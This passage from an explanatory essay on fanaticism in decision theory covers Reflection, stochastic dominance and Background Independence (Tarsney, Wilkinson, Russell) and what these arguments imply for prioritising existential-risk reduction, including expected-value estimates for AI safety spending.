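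Tarsney defends this dependence on ignorance with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who ever exists. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500 years. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a magic box will later give him a random number of further years, happy or unhappy and typically in the thousands, choosing the 100 years no longer guarantees him a total of at least 100 happy years. The gamble gives him a better chance of reaching that total or any other, so he should take it. If total welfare is what matters, the same reasoning applies when the uncertain years belong to strangers in distant galaxies.

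That is a good reason to gamble while the box is closed. But if Methuselah opened it before choosing, Tarsney's theory would again permit him to take the 100 years, whatever number he found.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson turns this oddity into an argument for fanaticism. He starts from an old objection to the view that what matters is the average value of lives. On that view, whether it is good to create a new person can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their lives affect the average that the new life raises or lowers. It seems absurd that we might need to study Egyptology to decide whether to have children.

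Wilkinson proposes Background Independence to avoid similar results for risky choices: if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same certain outcome to both. Bounded utility can violate this principle. With the utility function x/(x + 100), 100 lives for sure are better than a 60 per cent chance of 300. But if we also count 10,000 past lives in every outcome, the 60 per cent chance becomes better.

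Opponents of fanaticism who accept Background Independence face a subtler form of the objection. Suppose they hold that a 1 per cent chance of any prize, however large, is no better than value 1 for sure. Suppose also that the value of ancient Egyptian history is uncertain and follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 100. If the prize is 10,000, the risky option plus Egypt's value dominates the safe option plus Egypt's value, so it is better. The ranking then depends on how uncertain we are about Egypt, although we can't affect what happened there. The same argument works for any probability and sure value, given a wide enough background distribution and a large enough prize. Wilkinson concedes that depending on our uncertainty about Egypt is less damaging than depending on what actually happened there, and that a person may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a wide distribution.

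His final argument moves the uncertainty to the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and about which historians know less. Suppose that years of research would reveal exactly how much value its history contained. Once we knew the answer, Background Independence would apply, and whatever the answer was, we would conclude that the risky option was no better than the safe one. We can therefore predict this conclusion now. Yet until we do the research, stochastic dominance requires us to judge the risky option better.

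Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, since people who already know what they would conclude, whatever they discover, should be able to reach that conclusion without doing the research. He thinks it is more absurd than fanaticism. A fanatic avoids the problem because, with a large enough prize, the risky option is better both before and after the research.

### Russell's reply

Russell identifies the principle behind Wilkinson's complaint as Reflection. According to Reflection, if one prospect would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better now. Russell proves a more general version of Wilkinson's result that doesn't assume totalism. Stochastic dominance, Reflection and Background Independence together imply fanaticism if Compensation holds for losses as well as gains, so that changes far away can always make up for changes nearby.

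He then proves that stochastic dominance and Reflection by themselves imply that fanaticism is false. Suppose someone who ranks prospects by expected value faces two St Petersburg gambles on separate coins, and the second pays one unit more than the first for the same sequence of flips. The second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But if they learned what the second gamble pays, they would give up that amount, however large, to play the first. So the second gamble would not be better, whatever they learned. Reflection then implies that it is not better now, which contradicts stochastic dominance.

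The general proof replaces these gambles with the generalised St Petersburg gambles that any fanatic must accept. It follows that the premises of the Indus Valley argument cannot all be true. Fanatics who accept stochastic dominance also violate Reflection, so they can't object to their opponents' view on the grounds that it violates Reflection.

A fanatic might restrict Reflection to questions with finitely many possible answers, but the Indus Valley argument needs a question with infinitely many. If the background had only finitely many possible values, one of them would be the lowest. The risky option might add nothing to that value, while the safe option would be certain to end above it, so the risky option could not dominate the safe one.

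Russell also gives a separate argument for Reflection. Suppose one can take an option, leave it, or take it only if further information shows that taking it is at least as good as leaving it. The third choice uses more information, so it should not be worse than leaving it. But suppose taking it would be at least as good whatever one learned, and yet is not as good now. The third choice then amounts to taking it, and so is worse than leaving it.

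Strictly, this argument supports a second version of Reflection, under which one prospect is at least as good as another now if it would be at least as good whatever we might learn. That version also refutes fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance. Expected utility theory with bounded utility satisfies both versions, so the principle that Wilkinson used against the opponents of fanaticism supports the position of some of them.

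### The hike, the show and the sticker

The Indus Valley argument has a smaller problem with goods that we can't compare. Suppose a three-day hike is neither better nor worse than a one-person show. Adding a free sticker improves the hike but doesn't make it better than the show, so the two aren't exactly equal either. Russell uses these goods to present a puzzle called opaque sweetening, in which a coin toss decides between them.

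| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hike | Show |
| Sweetened | Hike and sticker | Show |
| Reversed | Show | Hike |

The sweetened prospect is better than the original, since it adds a sticker on heads and changes nothing on tails. The original and reversed prospects give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good. The sweetened prospect is therefore better than the reversed one. But on heads, the sweetened prospect gives a hike with a sticker and the reversed one gives a show, while on tails, the sweetened prospect gives a show and the reversed one gives a hike. The sweetened prospect is not better in either case, so Reflection implies that it is not better overall.

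Anyone who accepts both stochastic dominance and this version of Reflection must therefore hold that all outcomes are comparable. Russell is inclined to agree that they are, but doesn't want his argument to depend on such a controversial claim. A more common response is to give up this version of Reflection. The version about being at least as good doesn't create this problem, because neither the hike nor the show is at least as good as the other.

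This gives Tarsney a partial answer to the Indus Valley argument. In his theory, the risky option is better before the research, and afterwards neither option is better or worse, just as with the hike and the show. Losing a ranking this way is still odd, even though it isn't reversed, but theories that allow incomparability usually have this result. People who ignore small probabilities have a worse problem. If the chance of the prize is below their threshold, they will judge the safe option strictly better whatever the research reveals.

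### A weaker principle and four ways forward

Russell tries to repair Wilkinson's argument with the Sure Thing Principle, which is related to Reflection but weaker. Suppose two prospects are equally good if some event does not happen. According to the principle, the first is at least as good as the second overall exactly when it is at least as good given that the event happens. For example, if taking an offer and refusing it are equally good in cold weather, how they compare overall depends only on how they compare in hot weather. Applied repeatedly, the principle covers questions with any finite number of answers. Unlike Reflection, it is consistent with both fanaticism and incomparable goods.

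The repaired argument combines this principle with stochastic dominance, Background Independence and Compensation. It also needs Simple Comparability, the claim that a fair coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one is good, bad or neutral. Russell proves that these premises imply either fanaticism about gains or its counterpart for losses, the view that for any certain loss, a tiny chance of some large enough finite loss is worse.

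One of Russell's models helps to explain why. Suppose that n happy lives have utility −2^−n, so that utility rises from −1 towards a ceiling of 0. One life for sure has utility −0.5, and a coin toss between no lives and two has expected utility −0.625, so the sure life is better. Adding a life to every outcome halves every utility and leaves all rankings unchanged, so the model satisfies Background Independence without being fanatical about gains.

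But Background Independence also applies when we add unhappy lives. If one happy life is better than a coin toss between none and two, then no lives must be better than a coin toss between one unhappy life and one happy one. The same reasoning applies however many unhappy lives there already are, so the curve gets steeper with each one added and has no floor. Under the same formula, 10 unhappy lives have utility −1,024 and 30 have about −1.07 billion, so a one-in-a-million chance of 30 is worse than 10 for certain. A curve that bent the other way would have a floor but no ceiling, and a straight line would have neither.

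Reflection therefore counts against fanaticism, but a weaker principle with much the same motivation supports some form of it. Russell lists four ways to respond, assuming stochastic dominance and transitivity.

One option is to accept Reflection and reject fanaticism, most naturally by adopting bounded utility. We must then give up either Background Independence, in which case known facts about ancient Egypt can affect what we should do today, or Compensation, in which case a part of the universe can reach a point where no more value can be added to it.

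Another response is to reject Reflection but keep the Sure Thing Principle, as fanatics who maximise expected value must. Russell thinks this looks unprincipled, because the arguments from regret and the value of information support both principles in much the same way. One could reply that rules that hold in finite cases often don't hold in infinite ones, but the original Indus Valley argument would still fail, because it needs Reflection in an infinite case.

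Rejecting both principles permits risk-weighted utility and ignoring small probabilities, and it leaves fanaticism an open question. But it also means that gaining information can make a person's choices worse, even in cases with only a few possible outcomes.

The remaining response is to reject Simple Comparability, as Tarsney's theory does. With a suitable theory of value, this response keeps every other premise of the repaired argument and avoids fanaticism about both gains and losses. But then a coin toss between saving a million lives and losing one is not good, bad or neutral, unless uncertainty about the rest of the world determines which it is.

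## What the arguments imply for existential risk

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of another disaster that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Some philosophers think that reducing these risks should come before almost every other way of doing good. Their main argument multiplies a small probability by a vast number of future lives, so it depends on whether that is a reasonable way to choose or an example of fanaticism.

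### Bostrom's estimate and strong longtermism

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom first considers only people living on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 10^8, is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation.

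Bostrom's larger estimate, 10^52 lives, assumes that civilisation spreads through space and that most future minds run on computers. He calculates that even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering existential risk by just 1 in 10^20 is worth 10^20 lives in expectation. His figures give 10^30, a discrepancy that a reader raised in *help me understand this expected value calculation*.

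Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, compare spending on existential risk with bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that people never leave Earth and last about as long as a typical mammal species. These are the expected numbers of lives gained per $100:

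| Use of the money | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, only the AI work does more good per dollar than bednets, and its figures rest on the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Spending that sum would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They consider both figures cautious but say that no hard quantitative evidence exists.

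In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because preventing one catastrophe doesn't protect humanity from later ones. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely adds just one. For an expected future of a billion years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 10 million per century. People who think the risk is high now therefore need a reason to expect it to fall dramatically.

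They can reply that even a small chance of such a fall makes the expected future very long. Tarsney has examined how far the case for longtermism relies on such chances, using two simple models in which later events can cancel the effects of what we do today. Civilisation stays the same size in one model and expands through space in the other. The case looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views about the facts, it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Suppose an intervention's effects will almost certainly last 1,000 years but have a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion. That small chance adds 10,000 years to their expected duration, ten times as much as the likely outcome does.

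### Which probabilities are tiny

The probability of a catastrophe is not usually tiny. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. The probability that a particular programme prevents a catastrophe is much lower. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, a programme costing $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so. If the effect is proportional to the money spent, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance.

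Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible objections to their argument. They reply first that avoiding fanaticism may have implications that are too hard to accept, as Beckstead and Thomas's paradox suggests, and second that the probabilities aren't extremely small, at least for society as a whole. A 35-mile bicycle ride or a 500-mile drive carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt to reduce that risk.

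They concede that this second reply is less convincing for individuals. Their nearest everyday comparison is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They doubt that people wear one for that reason. They suggest trusting our intuitions about what society should do over our intuitions about very low probabilities. Even for society, though, the second reply covers only the chance of preventing a catastrophe. The higher estimates of future lives also rely on the chance that civilisation will spread beyond Earth. A credence of one in a billion that it fills the Solar System is enough for the estimate of 10^18.

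In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) similarly argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining voting, wearing seat belts or building safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive to say that preventing extinction should still come first if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

### One choice under several theories

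Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for sure or take a 1 in 10^10 chance of securing 10^16 lives, Bostrom's estimate of how many future lives Earth could support. This case is harder for longtermists than Greaves and MacAskill's own because the chance of success is smaller. On their figures, $4 million could either save 1,000 lives with bednets or buy a 1 in 25 million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe.

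Expected value theory ranks the long shot higher because it saves 10^6 lives in expectation. Someone who ignores probabilities below 0.00001 will save the 1,000 lives instead, even if the long shot could save 10^52.

With bounded utility, the answer depends on how quickly utility approaches its ceiling. Let x lives have utility x/(x + c), so that c lives give half the maximum utility. If c is 100, the sure thing of 1,000 lives has a utility of about 0.91, and the long shot has an expected utility of about 10^-10. If c is 10^16, the long shot has about 500 times the expected utility of the sure thing. The long shot is better than the sure thing when c is above about 10^13.

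The answer also depends on how many lives exist whatever the donor does. With this utility function and b such lives, the long shot is better when b + c is above about 10^13. Tarsney cites estimates of roughly 10^11 humans and more than 10^18 mammals in Earth's history. With c at 100, the donor should therefore save the 1,000 lives if only humans count, but take the long shot if past mammals count equally and had good lives.

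Stochastic dominance ranks the two options only if the donor is uncertain enough about how much value there is elsewhere. If that uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10^13 lives or more, the long shot dominates. Below about 7 × 10^12, it doesn't, and Tarsney's theory allows the donor to choose either option.

### Uncertainty about the universe

Tarsney estimates the lowest probability at which a long shot can dominate a sure good. It is roughly the size of the sure good divided by the interquartile range of our uncertainty about the total value in the universe, which is the width of the middle half of the distribution. He argues that this range is at least about 10^9 lives, and perhaps far more. With a range of 10^9, the threshold is about 1 in 10^9 for a sure good of one life, the figure Wilkinson attributes to him, and about one in a million for 1,000 lives. For the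 donor's long shot to dominate, the range would have to exceed 10^13 lives, which Tarsney's argument allows but does not establish.

Much of this uncertainty concerns life on other planets. We don't know how many planets are inhabited, how many beings live on them, or whether those beings' lives are good or bad on average. We also don't know how large the universe is. Tarsney cites evidence that it is at least about 7.7 times as large as the observable universe, but reports no known upper limit.

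Dominance also requires a distribution with heavy tails. Tarsney derives a distribution for the universe's volume, V, from an assumption that some cosmologists use about the curvature of space. Its density falls in proportion to V^(−5/3), which makes the tail much heavier than his theorems require. Further observations would do little to change this tail, because we can't tell very large finite universes apart by observing them. He adds that some credence in a heavy-tailed distribution is enough, since far enough from the centre that distribution outweighs any thinner-tailed alternatives.

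The argument also needs some chance that lives elsewhere are bad on average. Otherwise the total value elsewhere would have a lower bound, and a long shot that might add nothing to that bound could not dominate a sure gain.

Another assumption is that the background is independent of the donor's choice and its result. This might be false if the same facts determine both how often civilisations elsewhere survive and how likely ours is to survive. For example, if civilisations nearly always destroy themselves, there may be less value elsewhere and less chance that the donor's project secures a long future.

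Tarsney thinks the most serious objection is that the universe may contain infinitely many beings. He assumes that the correct theory of value can still compare infinite worlds, but says that how his results extend to them depends on that theory. He also points out that infinite worlds are at least as difficult for expected value theory.

If background uncertainty makes a one-in-a-billion gamble dominate, Tarsney thinks we should accept the result. He considers the case for stochastic dominance much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles.

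### Changing a middling probability

In the donor's choice above, the 10^16 lives are possible only if the long shot succeeds. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real choices about existential risk are different, because humanity already has a substantial chance of survival, which a donor can raise slightly. The donor's chance of making a difference is tiny, but Tarsney thinks we should care about how things turn out rather than about the difference we make.

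Tail discounting, a form of small-probability discounting, ignores outcomes at the extreme ends of the probability distribution, but it can still favour tiny reductions in existential risk. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and enjoying 10^16 more lives, and a donation raises that chance by 1 in 10^10. Survival and extinction are both too probable to fall entirely within the ignored extremes. Even with a threshold of 0.00001, tail discounting therefore values the donation at about a million lives, as expected value theory does. Bounded utility can also favour tiny reductions in risk if the future will probably be excellent anyway.

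Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, also argues that people who discount small probabilities can be longtermists. She answers three arguments to the contrary:

- **The risk is too small to count.** This is implausible if we consider all existential risks this century together.
- **The future is too small.** Even if we ignore the most improbable futures, the expected number of future people may still be large enough.
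- **No individual is likely to make a difference.** This is a problem for people who ignore improbable states of the world, since any state in which one donation prevents extinction is very improbable. It is not a problem for tail discounting.

If everyone accepted the third argument, people could fail to prevent a catastrophe that they could have prevented together. A million donors who each reduced the risk by 1 in 10^10 would together reduce it by 1 in 10,000, which is above the threshold of 1 in 100,000. Kosonen discusses the idea that each person should therefore consider what the group can achieve, but she finds problems with it.

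Tarsney then shows why it is difficult for any theory to reject all such trades. Suppose a theory always prefers one more life saved for sure to a one-in-a-million increase in the probability of a better outcome, however much better. The following table uses three equally likely states instead of a million, and shows how many lives each option saves:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
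| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step from A to D adds one life in all three states and then removes four from a different state. A theory that treats a change of one third in probability as negligible ranks B above A, C above B, and D above C. But A is better than D, because it saves four lives for sure instead of three. With a million states, each step would add one life in every state and then remove 1,000,001 from a different state. After a million steps, every state would again have one fewer life saved than at the start.

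A theory that always refuses to trade a sure improvement for such a small change in probability must therefore have preferences that go in a circle, fail to prefer a sure better outcome to a sure worse one, or deny that every outcome can be improved. Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid these problems by sometimes making that trade. Tarsney describes a form of discounting that never makes it, but its preferences go in a circle. If it ignored only differences in probability smaller than 1 in 10^15, the circle could have at least 10^15 steps, which would make it hard to exploit in practice.

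This is why Tarsney prefers the view that we may lack a preference in these cases. A person could then choose B over A and C over B, treat those choices as settling their preferences, and refuse to move to D. This lets a donor choose sure benefits over small reductions in existential risk many times without completing the cycle. The view does not support the stronger claim that donors must always choose the sure benefits.

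### Uncertainty about moral theories

A donor who finds a bounded theory convincing may still have some doubts about it. If the donor maximises expected value across moral theories, Beckstead and Thomas's argument from Harsanyi's theorem applies, and even slight doubts can determine the choice. Suppose the donor is almost certain of the bounded theory above, with c equal to 100, but has a credence of 1 in 10,000 in a theory that gives every life the same utility. Suppose also that both theories assign the same value to the first life, so that x lives have a utility of about x/100 under the second theory.

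Saving 1,000 lives then has an expected utility of about 0.91, nearly all of it from the bounded theory. The long shot has an expected utility of about 1, nearly all of it from the other theory. The donor should take the long shot, despite being 99.99 per cent certain of a theory that strongly favours the sure thing. Even if the donor's credence in the other theory were lower, a large enough prize would still make the long shot the better choice.

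Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, agrees that bounded theories don't solve this problem, but treats it as an objection to maximising expected value across moral theories. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who defend that method, reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem and that both cases probably have the same best solution. Baker doubts this because a person might deal with uncertainty about facts by adopting a bounded utility function, but someone uncertain about morality can't rule out every theory on which value has no limit.

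Another proposal is to rescale moral theories so that none can dominate the others just by assigning enormous values. Baker argues that this prevents fanaticism but makes the method insensitive to how much is at stake according to each theory. That sensitivity was a large part of the method's appeal. For example, it explains why someone with only a one-third credence in Kantian ethics might refuse to tell a trivial lie. The lie would be seriously wrong if Kant were right and would do little good if utilitarianism were right.

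Baker concludes that the method is much less plausible than rivals that aren't fanatical. A donor who agrees can keep a bounded theory despite slight doubts about it, but needs another way to decide how much those doubts should matter.
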